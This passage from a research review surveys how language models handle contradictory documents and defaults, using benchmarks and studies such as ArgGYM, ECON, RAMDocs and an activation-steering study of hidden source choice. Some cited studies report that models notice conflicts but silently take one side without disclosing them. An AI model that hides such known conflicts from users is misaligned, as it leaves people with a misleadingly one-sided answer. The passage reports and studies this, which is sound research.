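A model may answer yes to 1934 and no to 1931 because it learned the 1934 date in training. Its answers would then fit the single-reading pattern without showing how it handles two documents that disagree. Asking the question first without any documents controls for this.

Song and colleagues tested what a model already knew by offering it a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the order of the three options three times and kept only the questions on which the model gave the same answer each time. They then sorted these into questions the model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly and questions it didn't know. The last group is the right one for testing conflicts between documents. A tester can also invent the bridge so that the model can't already know its opening year, though a model may treat documents about an unheard-of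 bridge differently from documents about a famous one.

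## Do models reason skeptically in formal tests?

In a formal test, a named logic determines the right answer to every question. Such a test can measure whether a model can work out what a skeptical or credulous reasoner would accept when told which standard to use, and which standard it uses when not told. By 2026, the best model in the largest test could apply a named standard almost perfectly, while most of the others usually made mistakes. The evidence on which standard models use by default is older and harder to interpret.

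### Default rules that tie

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Each yes-or-no question listed premises and asked whether "we can defeasibly infer" a conclusion, meaning one that new information could overturn. Each pattern came in 20 versions with ordinary words and 20 with invented ones such as "zarpies", so that models couldn't answer simply by recalling facts about dogs or birds.

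None of these models came out after 2024. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left for future work any tests of models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

In the Nixon diamond, two rules conflict and neither takes priority. The answer key is skeptical, so the right answer to whether one can infer that Nixon was a pacifist is no. The stronger Claude models gave that answer more than 80% of the time. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored below 50%, answering yes more often than no. The paper's results for GPT-4o contradict each other. One passage reports that its versions scored at or below chance on the diamond, and another reports a score of 100% for a version whose date matches neither of the two the paper lists.

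Models did better when the default conflicted with a fact rather than with another rule. In one problem, they were told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly. In 87% of cases, averaged over all 28 models, they correctly did not infer that Tweety flies. That problem has only one reading, because a fact overrides a default. So even models that handled exceptions well could still go wrong when two rules conflicted and neither took priority.

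The overall scores don't show this difference. On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.0%, and the GPT-4 Turbo version that failed the diamond still scored 91.2%. The paper gives chance as 50%, but a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. Llama 2 13B and Microsoft's Phi-2 scored roughly 80%.

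### What a "no" on the diamond shows

The question's wording lets a skeptic answer "no" without denying that Nixon was a pacifist, because "no" here means that the conclusion doesn't follow.

But a model that follows the Republican rule will also answer no. As with the bridge's opening year, one question isn't enough, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken don't say whether they also asked if we can infer that Nixon was *not* a pacifist. Their example of a related pattern, about Quakers who are Republicans, also asks only whether such people are pacifists. The below-chance result for GPT-4 Turbo is therefore evidence against skepticism, but it doesn't show which other stance the model took, if any.

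A correct answer may also have little to do with reasoning. The Code Llama models, which Meta built for programming, did well on the diamond, although the largest got only 6.5% of all the core questions right.

Even a sensible-looking explanation can rest on a misreading. GPT-4 was asked to explain its reasoning about two invented kinds of creature, snerfs, who are happy, and quandles, who are not. It treated these rules of thumb as universal laws, concluded that a snerf who was also a quandle would be a contradiction, and declined to infer that such a creature is happy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken list this response among the reasoning errors, although "no" is the correct answer in their own key.

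That misreading was common. For the simplest pattern (dogs have tails, David is a dog, so David has a tail), the 28 models accepted the default inference 80.5% of the time on average. The conclusion doesn't follow *deductively*, because some dogs lack tails, but when asked, the models said so only 25% of the time. Asking for step-by-step explanations didn't fix the problem. Among models that scored above 75% without explanations, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, though both versions of GPT-4o improved.

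The phrase "defeasibly infer" implies that rules have exceptions, but doesn't specify what to do when two rules tie. The diamond therefore comes fairly close to measuring a stance that the prompt doesn't dictate. But ordinary users don't talk this way, and changing the wording changed the answers. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tried several phrasings of a problem about two dogs, one of which has no tail. Asking whether we can "defeasibly conclude" that the other dog has a tail gave almost the same pattern of answers as the original question, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.54 with "is it reasonable to conclude", and to about zero when they also moved the premises into an if-clause. A model that seems skeptical when questioned in logicians' terms may therefore not be skeptical when questioned in everyday English.

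Irrelevant information can also change models' answers. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) found that models gave inconsistent answers about statements like "birds fly" when the prompt added a supporting example, such as "owls fly", or something unrelated, such as "lions have manes". Neither addition conflicts with the statement, so credulous and skeptical reasoners alike should keep their original answers.

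### The extended diamond

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested a floating conclusion. In their extended diamond, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active. The expected answer is that we can infer Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was politically active. They left this pattern out of the 15 uncontroversial ones.

Since all three main stances accept floating conclusions, a "yes" here would only count against the stricter skepticism that rejects them.

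It may not even do that. The premises don't include the fact that a dove can't be a hawk. People know this about politics, so the ordinary version does contain a conflict. But if the invented version only replaces "doves" and "hawks" with made-up words, Nixon's counterpart can be both, so there is only one reading and the conclusion doesn't float. A better version would state the incompatibility, as another of the 20 patterns does with "pacifists are not hawks".

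The tests with worked examples cannot show whether models would solve this pattern unaided, because the prompt included the extended diamond itself as an example, with its correct answer.

### Seeing the contradiction

Some of the wrong answers on the diamond may come from models applying one rule and overlooking the other, rather than from a stance toward the conflict. GPT-4o, which is from the same generation as the models Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested, missed most of the contradictions in the fictional-map test. Newer reasoning models may overlook fewer conflicts, since o4-mini detected nearly all of the map's contradictions.

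Flagging a contradiction is a separate skill from working out what still follows from the evidence. A model could report that the bridge documents disagree and then wrongly conclude that nothing can be known about the bridge, not even that it is made of iron.

### Arguments, attacks and preferences

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests that second skill with prompts that specify which standard to apply. The benchmark uses ASPIC+, a formalism for building the arguments in Dung's framework from premises and rules. The rules are either strict (no exceptions) or defeasible (exceptions allowed). An argument consists of premises and the rules that lead from them to a conclusion.

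Other arguments can attack it at three points. Take the argument that the bridge opened in 1931 because Document A gives that year:

- Evidence that the smudged year in Document A is really 1937 attacks the *premise*.
- Document B's report that the bridge opened in 1934 attacks the *conclusion*.
- Evidence that the writer of Document A was guessing attacks the *step* from "the document gives this year" to "this is the year", without supporting any other date.

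Preferences then determine whether some of these attacks succeed. If Document B is more reliable than Document A, the 1934 claim's attack on the 1931 claim succeeds and the reverse attack fails, so the 1934 claim is "justified" and the 1931 claim is "overruled". If neither document is preferred, both attacks succeed and both claims are "undecided".

Arguments with several steps need a rule for comparing their strength. Suppose a worn plate on the bridge seems to read 1931, and such plates usually give the opening year. Reading the date is a weak inference, while taking it as the opening year is a strong one. A newspaper report of medium strength gives 1934. The *last-link* principle compares only the final steps, so the argument from the plate is stronger. The *weakest-link* principle compares whole chains, and in the version where one weak step is enough to make a chain weaker, the argument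 from the newspaper is stronger. ArgGYM uses both principles and tells the model which one applies.

The benchmark has 1,440 problems, spread evenly over 12 tasks, 15 levels of structural complexity and four ways of comparing arguments. In some tasks the model must determine the status of claims, and in others it must change a set of arguments so that a given claim wins or loses. A program computes the right answers, and Deveci and colleagues checked it against a separately written program, which gave the same status for every claim.

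The test covered 18 models, many at several levels of reasoning effort. An answer counted as a success only if all of it was right. Success rates ranged from 0% for the smallest model to 82.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. The test didn't include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

Eleven of the 12 tasks use Dung's grounded extension, so the overall score mostly reflects how well a model applies the narrower kind of skepticism, which excludes floating conclusions. A model that used ordinary skepticism would lose points wherever the two differ.

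### Switching between skeptical and credulous acceptance

The remaining task, *semantics_query*, varies the standard of acceptance. It covers grounded acceptance, skeptical and credulous acceptance under preferred extensions, and two other standards from argumentation theory, eager and stable.

The standard matters in the earlier example with four arguments, whose preferred extensions are {*w*, *z*} and {*x*, *z*}.

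| Argument | Grounded | Skeptical (every preferred extension) | Credulous (at least one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | – | – | accepted |
| *x* | – | – | accepted |
| *y* | – | – | – |
| *z* | – | accepted | accepted |

A model that always used the same standard, regardless of the instruction, would get some of these wrong. The next table shows results for six of the models, each at its best overall setting. The last column shows scores with partial credit for individual labels.

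| Model | All 12 tasks, complete success | *semantics_query*, complete success | *semantics_query*, partial credit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 98.3% | 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 15.8% | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 22.5% | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2% | 18.3% | 77.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 13.3% | 70.6 |

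Gemini 3.8 Flash can evidently compute what each kind of reasoner would accept. The models in the lower rows get most individual labels right but rarely get a whole problem right. Deveci and colleagues found a wrong judgment in 98% of 2,127 failed answers to this task, drawn from 20 combinations of model and setting, so formatting alone explains few of the failures.

Because the scores combine all the standards, they don't show whether models find skeptical acceptance harder than credulous acceptance, or whether a model that fails tends to fall back on one of them. Separate scores would help, because a model that did well on credulous questions but badly on skeptical ones might be stopping at the first reading that supports a claim.

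More reasoning helped some models a lot, but not all. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 67.5% of these problems at low effort, 92.5% at medium and 98.3% at high, but turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3.5 35B's success rate from 30.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning on, solved 62.5% of the problems in the five simplest levels but only 5% in the five most complex. Gemini 3.8 Flash still solved 97.5% of the problems in those five most complex levels.

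### "Undecided" is a hard answer

In another ArgGYM task, the model labels each claim as justified, overruled or undecided under the grounded standard. The prompt explains all three labels, but models still made more errors on claims whose correct label was "undecided" in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and setting that Deveci and colleagues analyzed. Long chains of reasoning lowered accuracy in 19 of the 20, while the number of claims in the question made no clear difference.

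The result matters for skepticism because conflicting claims that tie should be labeled "undecided". It suggests that models have particular trouble withholding judgment, even when the prompt specifies exactly when to do so. But the analysis doesn't show which wrong label they chose. A model that misapplied a skeptical rule by calling one of two tied claims justified and the other overruled would look as if it had taken a single reading.

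Misjudging the strength of arguments could produce such mistakes. On this task, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort solved 96.7% of the last-link problems and 26.7% of the weakest-link ones. The two groups contained different problems, so the principle alone may not explain the gap. Deveci and colleagues therefore tested a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on the same problems under both principles. Switching the weakest-link problems to last-link raised its success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching the last-link problems to weakest-link lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

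### From symbols to sentences

Almost all of ArgGYM's problems are written in symbols, such as a rule that "ls2" normally leads to "ik2". This prevents a model from using what it already knows, but documents aren't written this way.

Models that do well on ArgGYM also tend to do well on some tests in ordinary language, but not on others. Deveci and colleagues compared how 12 combinations of model and setting ranked on several benchmarks. ArgGYM rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with rankings on a test of whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion, but −0.38 with rankings on DEFREASING, a test of how categories inherit properties. Computing acceptance in a formal system doesn't seem to be the same ability as reasoning well with exceptions in general.

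The contrast is clearest for Qwen3.5 4B, which solved only 22% of the ArgGYM problems but answered 93% of the BoardgameQA questions correctly. The texts in BoardgameQA contain contradictions but say which source takes priority. Following a stated priority is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model is credulous or skeptical, because the priority leaves only one reading.

The same model almost never withdrew an earlier conclusion in Belief-R, which tests whether models revise conclusions when new evidence calls for it. In that respect it behaved like a reasoner that picks one reading and keeps it, though it may have failed to recognize that the new evidence mattered.

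Deveci and colleagues mention a newer benchmark, DeReLab (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which generates belief-updating problems with formally verified answers. Such a benchmark could show which stance a model takes by default only if it included conflicts that no priority settles, asked about both sides, and did not tell the model which standard to apply.

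## What do models do when supplied documents contradict each other?

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model which standard of acceptance to apply. A user asks when the bridge opened, a search step puts Documents A and B in the prompt, and the model answers in its own words. The models researchers have tested often give one document's answer without mentioning the other, sometimes even when the prompt asks them to report disagreements.

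### Five possible responses

| Response | Example | Nearest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a side silently | "It opened in 1931." | Single-reading |
| Takes a side and discloses the conflict | "It opened in 1931, although Document B says 1934." | Single-reading |
| Reports both without choosing | "Document A says 1931 and Document B says 1934." | Skeptical |
| Abstains | "The documents don't settle the year." | Skeptical |
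| Merges the claims | "It opened in 1931 and 1934." | Credulous or none |

Models' responses correspond only loosely to the stances. A single-reading model would write "it opened in 1931", but so might a credulous model that had to name one year, or a model that overlooked Document B. Whether a model mentions the conflict doesn't distinguish the stances either, because they concern which claims a reasoner accepts, and a reasoner can accept a claim with or without mentioning the evidence against it.

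The answer "Document A says 1931 and Document B says 1934" truthfully describes the documents without accepting either year, so a reasoner with any of the three stances could give it. It looks skeptical only because the model stopped there when the user wanted a year. A model more cautious than a skeptic could also abstain, and it would refuse to say whether the bridge is listed or even whether it is iron.

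Models can merge conflicting documents in several ways. A model that calls both years acceptable answers is credulous. A model that says the bridge opened in both years makes a claim that no reading supports and no stance allows. A model might also write that half the bridge opened in 1931 and the rest in 1934, which reconciles the documents by giving up the background fact that a bridge opens only once. A skeptic would accept "It opened in the early 1930s" because it follows on both readings. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "source blending" for an answer that ignores a substantive conflict and combines the sources into one unqualified conclusion. By that definition, even "the early 1930s" could count as blending if the model didn't mention the disagreement.

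Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, sorted real replies in a similar way. They gave two of Anthropic's models from early 2024 120 questions, each with two texts that supported different answers, had the models reason step by step before answering, and labeled the replies by hand. The table covers only questions on which the model gave neither of the two answers when it saw no documents, so its parametric memory was less likely to determine its reply.

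| Reply | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the conflict and declines to answer | 36.1% | 25.3% |
| Points out the conflict and prefers the more reliable text | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| Points out the conflict and decides from its own knowledge | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Chooses one answer without a reasonable explanation | 20.8% | 34.9% |
| Treats both answers as acceptable | 29.2% | 25.3% |
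| Other | 4.2% | 4.8% |

(The columns add up to about 105%, presumably because some replies got two labels.)

Neither model always responded the same way. Sonnet's most common reply was the skeptical one, but it treated both answers as acceptable almost as often, which is the clearest sign of credulous acceptance in any of these studies. Cheng and colleagues regard both kinds of reply as relatively objective because they leave the decision to the user, although the two stances are opposites. Models declined to answer more often when the texts disagreed sharply, and tended to combine the compatible parts when the disagreement was slight.

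When a model silently picks one side, it may sometimes have missed the conflict. When Cheng and colleagues asked models directly whether two short texts conflicted, Claude 3 Sonnet found 73% of the conflicts, GPT-4 found 66% and Mixtral 8x7B only 23%. False alarms were rare. Conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to detect, like the one about Victor the teaching assistant, are harder to find. *MAGIC* (2025), a benchmark of such conflicts, reports that both open and proprietary models struggled with them and often couldn't locate the contradiction.

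### Conflicts in real search results

Three datasets from 2024 moved this research from invented conflicts to real ones. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) introduced ConflictingQA, which pairs contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with web paragraphs that argue for each side. The model saw one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and had to choose one of those answers. Wan and colleagues paired each paragraph with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

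Relevance to the question affected the win rate much more than style did. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially, while changes that might impress a human reader, such as adding scientific references, had little effect or a negative one. When Wan and colleagues asked a model to rate how convincing a paragraph was on its own, the ratings barely correlated with the win rates. But the format forces every model to take a side, so these results don't show whether a model would have chosen a side unprompted.

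In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) checked whether plain factual questions produce conflicting search results, as contentious ones do. They searched Google for 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous, and had annotators look for different answers in the top ten results. About 25% of the questions had at least two answers and 10% had at least three. For instance, a search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned July 2011, June 2003 and "end of the 2010s".

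The 25% figure is rough. Only one annotator judged each question, and when a researcher rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The definition of conflict is also broad, covering any question where different search results lead to different answers, even if the texts don't strictly contradict each other.

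In a test on the QACC dataset, all three models did worse on questions with conflicting results. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the reference answer exactly in 42.5% of cases with conflicts and 54.1% of cases without. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 35.8% and 53.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 42.5% and 52.0%. QACC counts only the annotator's chosen answer as correct. When results conflicted, annotators most often chose an answer because more results supported it than any other. A model that reported two answers would get no credit for an exact match, so the lower scores don't show whether models chose the wrong answer or declined to choose.

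Hou and colleagues took the conflicts in the third dataset, WikiContradict, from real contradictions in Wikipedia.

### Ambiguous questions and false documents

Documents can give different answers without contradicting each other. Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the documents give 1963, 1956 and 1998. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor with the same name in 1956, so both years are right. The 1998 date comes from a doctored text about the basketball player. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built the dataset RAMDocs from cases like this. A good answer would give 1963 and 1956, say which person each belongs to, and leave out 1998.

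Listing both 1963 and 1956 isn't credulous, because they can both be correct. The documents conflict over whether 1963 or 1998 is right for the basketball player, and the dataset's expected answer for that player is 1963.

On average, each of the 500 questions in RAMDocs has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, about 1.7 of which are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one, so a model that wrote "most documents say 1963, but one says 1998" would apparently fail, even though it had disclosed a real conflict.

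Wang and colleagues also propose a debate method, MADAM-RAG:

1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. The first copies see the combined answer and can defend or revise their own.
4. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no copy changes its answer, and the aggregator's last answer is the final one.

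The first step is somewhat credulous, since every document gets an advocate no matter how many others contradict it. The aggregator then selects which answers to keep. The next table compares this method with putting all the documents in one prompt. In FaithEval, one document gives the right answer and another gives a false one, while AmbigDocs contains only ambiguous questions.

| Model | FaithEval, one prompt → debate | AmbigDocs, one prompt → debate | RAMDocs, one prompt → debate |
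|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

Debate helped in every case, but only by two to six points on RAMDocs, where a model has to keep some of the competing answers and reject others. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% on FaithEval with no documents, so putting the conflicting documents in one prompt lowered its score.

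It isn't obvious how any method should recognize the false documents. Wang and colleagues made them by replacing the correct answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one, so the text contains few signs that it is false. In one experiment, they used 200 questions with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer, then added up to three documents that all gave the same false answer. The scores of the two methods they compared with debate fell by 46%. The debate method's score also fell, but it remained the highest. If three documents give 1998 and one gives 1963, someone who knows nothing else has no good reason to prefer 1963. A model would probably have to use its parametric memory to answer correctly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it handled the documents badly.

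Newer models can also settle on the wrong answer when the evidence is enough to find the right one. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents, which search and read many documents before answering. It uses questions where summaries or outdated reports are misleading but the underlying records contain the answer. The accuracy of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points when the misleading material was present. The paper attributes such failures to agents accepting an attractive direct answer without consistently checking it against the records.

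### Health questions with opposing documents

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured how contradictory documents affect a model's confidence as well as its answers. They used 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web document that supports the correct answer and one that opposes it. For example, the documents in one pair contradict each other on whether vaping is harmful. Six models with downloadable weights and 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions under five conditions. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the higher of the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

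| Documents supplied | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct one only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect one only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.1.

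When the models received both documents with the correct one first, they were on average no more accurate than with no documents. Reversing the order lowered the accuracy of all six models and changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of their answers, depending on the model. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also reports that document order affected the results when five models checked scientific claims and news rumors.

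The definitions of the stances don't mention document order. A single-reading model that always picks the first document would still answer from one reading each time, but its choice would not depend on the documents' content. A skeptic would have to guess in a yes/no format, so its answers might also change with the order, but its confidence should then be close to 50% unless it already knew the answer. The models' confidence did not fall nearly that far. Adding the incorrect document after the correct one lowered it by about 5 percentage points on average, and adding it before lowered it by 6. Four of the six models even became more certain when a correct document was added before an incorrect one that they had previously seen alone.

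Because a model's confidence is a poor guide here, Han and colleagues designed another score for deciding when a system should withhold an answer:

*s* = (1 − *α*)*c* − *αr*

Here *c* is the model's confidence, *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong despite high confidence, and *α* is a weight, which they set to 0.5. If one answer has confidence 0.9 and risk 0.6, and another has confidence 0.8 and risk 0.1, their scores are 0.15 and 0.35. The system would therefore give the second answer before the first, although the model was more confident in the first.

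When the incorrect document came first, using this score to choose which questions to answer gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. The mean gain was 3.6 percentage points when the system aimed to answer 75% of the questions, 10.4 points at 50% and 14.4 points at 25%. But the risk estimate comes from a separate classifier, which must be trained on questions with known answers under the same condition. A version designed to work across conditions was worse than confidence alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer would therefore need labeled examples that resemble the conflicts the system will handle.

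This kind of abstention relies on a score that identifies the disputes in which the model has probably chosen the right side. It isn't skepticism, because every question in the two mixed conditions has contradictory documents, and a skeptic who relied only on those documents would answer none of the questions.

### Finding a silent choice inside the model

When a model gives one document's answer, its reply doesn't show whether the other document affected it. Assefa and Cho (2026) therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in *Hidden Commitment*. They mainly studied Qwen3.5 0.8B, which has about 800 million parameters, using questions with two long documents that gave incompatible answers. For example, the first document said that Ireland gained independence in 1922, and the second said 1985.

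The model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each of its 24 layers updates that list in turn. One can think of the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that separates answers from Document 1 and answers from Document 2. Assefa and Cho found one as follows:

1. They recorded the activations entering layer 13 at the tokens where the model stated its answer.
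2. They averaged them separately for answers from Document 1 (*μ*₁) and answers from Document 2 (*μ*₂).
3. They took the difference between the averages and scaled it to length one: *v* = (*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) / ‖*μ*₂ − *μ*₁‖.
4. For each new question, they measured how far the activations lay along *v*. A high value predicted an answer from Document 2, and a low value an answer from Document 1.

In 99.4% of comparisons on new questions, an answer from Document 2 had a higher value than an answer from Document 1. The method worked equally well after Assefa and Cho swapped the documents, which suggests that the direction reflects which document the model uses rather than which answer is true.

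But activations from the end of the prompt or the start of the reply were much less predictive than those from the answer itself, so the direction might only reflect the words the model was already writing.

To find out whether it also influences the choice, Assefa and Cho pushed the activations along it. If *h* is the list of numbers for a token, they replaced it with

*h* + *δ* · RMS(*h*) · *v*

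where RMS(*h*) measures the typical size of the numbers in *h*, and *δ* sets the strength and sign of the push. They made this change at the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer. Researchers call the technique *steering*.

The steering test used 100 questions with the documents in both orders, for a total of 200 cases. Without steering, the model answered from Document 2 in 51.5% of them. With *δ* = 3 this rose to 74.7% of the cases with a clear choice, and with *δ* = −3 it fell to 32.2%. Steering equally strongly in a random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%. The tested direction therefore influences which document the model answers from, although most answers stayed the same. With positive steering, 41 answers switched from Document 1 to Document 2, and one switched the other way.

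The prediction also worked in Google's Gemma 3 1B, but steering had a much smaller effect there. It changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 attempts, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction.

The conflict itself also seems to affect the model's processing. Assefa and Cho identified about 156 neurons in Qwen whose output feeds the source-choice direction. These neurons produced a stronger signal when the documents contradicted each other than when the prompt contained the same document twice or only one document. So a model that answers without mentioning the disagreement may still have processed it. However, the signal could also arise because two answers were both likely next words, even if the model didn't represent that its sources disagree.

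### Disclosure as a separate signal

Assefa and Cho then told Qwen to mention any conflict between the documents, and had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sort the 1,500 replies.

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took a side without disclosing the conflict | 707 | 47.1% |
| Disclosed the conflict but still took a side | 193 | 12.9% |
| Disclosed the conflict and took no side | 336 | 22.4% |
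| Vague or poor answer | 83 | 5.5% |
| Cut off before the end | 181 | 12.1% |

The model disclosed the conflict in 35.3% of its replies, or 40% excluding replies that were cut off. In a separate check of 1,443 replies to the ordinary prompt, the model disclosed the conflict in only 10.9%, and in eight replies it did so without taking a side. The low disclosure rate may partly reflect the prompt's instruction to resolve any conflict between the documents and known facts.

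Assefa and Cho used the same method to look for a disclosure direction, comparing replies that disclosed the conflict with replies that silently took a side. The best disclosure direction was at layer 17, just before the reply began, whereas the source-choice direction was clearest at layer 13, while the model stated its answer. The disclosure direction was also less reliable. Replies that disclosed the conflict had a higher value along it than replies that didn't in 77% of comparisons, or 86% counting only disclosures that took no side. Gemma showed a similar difference in layer and timing.

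Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and disclosing the conflict are separate internal states. The differences in layer and timing support this, but the lower accuracy is weaker evidence because they found the disclosure labels noisy. Judging whether a passing remark about another date counts as disclosure is harder than telling which of two dates a reply gives.

If the states are separate, steering might produce disclosure where the prompt had failed. Assefa and Cho took 109 replies in which Qwen had silently chosen a side despite the instruction, all on questions where it hadn't known either answer without the documents. Steering along the disclosure direction made Qwen disclose the conflict in 20 cases, and stronger steering raised this to 29. Adding a second direction, at layer 23, that separated noncommittal replies from decided ones worked best. With both, Qwen disclosed the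 conflict in 46 of the 109 cases (42%) and took no side in 27 of them. It still gave a one-sided answer in 56.

In one of these cases, the documents gave both 1996 and 1989 as the date of the first Pokémon game. Qwen originally answered 1989 and didn't mention 1996. After steering, it reported both dates and said it couldn't tell from the documents which was correct.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and Assefa and Cho point out that larger models may handle competing sources in different layers or by different mechanisms. They demonstrated disclosure steering only in Qwen, with its extended reasoning turned off. The questions also cover just one kind of conflict, mostly between two documents that give different short factual answers.

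Larger models also recognize conflicts that they don't mention, at least when the conflict is between instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with pairs of incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. While carrying out a task, they acknowledged it in only 22%, hinted at tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in the remaining 42%. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which recognized nearly every conflict when asked but rarely mentioned one in its answers. Failure to notice the conflict can't explain this pattern. The rates may be different for contradictory documents.

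### One question per conflict

Most of these benchmarks include only one question about each conflict. If Qwen answers that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989, researchers don't ask it in a fresh conversation whether the game came out in 1996, so the answer can't distinguish a credulous model, which would accept both dates, from a single-reading one. Even the experiments that reverse the order of the documents repeat the same question, so they can show that a model's choice is unstable but not that it would accept both claims.

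*Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) gets more information from a single reply by using a language model to split it into separate answers and list the pairs that the reply presents as conflicting. It then measures what share of the real conflicts the reply identified, and what share of the conflicts it reported were real. These measures can distinguish a reply that presents two dates as conflicting from one that presents them as compatible, but they can't show whether a model that mentioned only one date would have accepted the other.

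The benchmarks also rarely ask about floating conclusions. Both dates for the Pokémon game are before 2000, so a skeptic should say that it came out in the twentieth century while declining to name the year. Existing datasets contain the documents for full query sets, so a tester would only have to write the missing questions.

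## What do models do when a document contradicts what they already know?

Suppose again that a model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1934, and that its prompt contains only Document A (the bridge is iron and opened in 1931) and Document C (bridges opened before 1940 are listed). If parametric memory counts as another source, there are two readings, one in which the bridge opened in 1931 and one in which it opened in 1934.

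| Question | Skeptical | Credulous | Single-reading (document's year) | Single-reading (remembered year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931? | ? | yes | yes | no |
| Opened in 1934? | ? | yes | no | yes |
| Listed? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Made of iron? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

("?" again stands for "cannot be determined".)

In most experiments, models side with the document if it is the only one and reads plausibly, and they often don't mention that they had a different answer.

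### Stubbornness is not skepticism

A model that answers 1934 whatever the documents contain favors the answer its memory supports. This may look like skepticism because the model rejects what it reads, but a skeptical model wouldn't accept 1934 either while a document contradicts it.

The 1934 reading still includes Document A's claim that the bridge is iron, because nothing in the model's memory contradicts it. All three stances include this claim, but a model that ignored documents completely would say that it couldn't determine the material.

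Calling a model credulous because its answers follow its documents is the opposite mistake. If it answers yes to 1931 and no to 1934, it is also a single-reading model. Most of these experiments, like the tests with contradictory documents, include only one question per conflict, so they can't distinguish a credulous model from a single-reading one.

### How the experiments work

The usual procedure has five steps, though some studies skip the second.

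1. Ask the question without any document, and record this *closed-book* answer.
2. Check that the answer is stable, for instance by rewording the question.
3. Supply a document that supports a different answer, and ask again.
4. Record whether the model kept its answer, adopted the document's answer or gave neither.
5. Compare both answers with the truth.

The last step matters because switching to the document's answer is an error if the model's memory was right, but an improvement if memory was wrong and the document is right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) point out in *ClashEval* that if every document in a test were false, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all.

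A common summary of the results is the memorization ratio. If a model keeps its closed-book answer *f*ₘ times and adopts the document's answer *f*꜀ times, the ratio is

*M* = *f*ₘ / (*f*ₘ + *f*꜀)

A ratio that counts only kept and switched answers leaves out every case in which the model declined to choose. Suppose one model keeps its answer in 50 of 100 cases and switches in the other 50, while another says "uncertain" in 90 cases, keeps its answer in five and switches in five. Both have a ratio of 50%, although the second is skeptical in nearly every case.

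### Early findings: receptive, but biased

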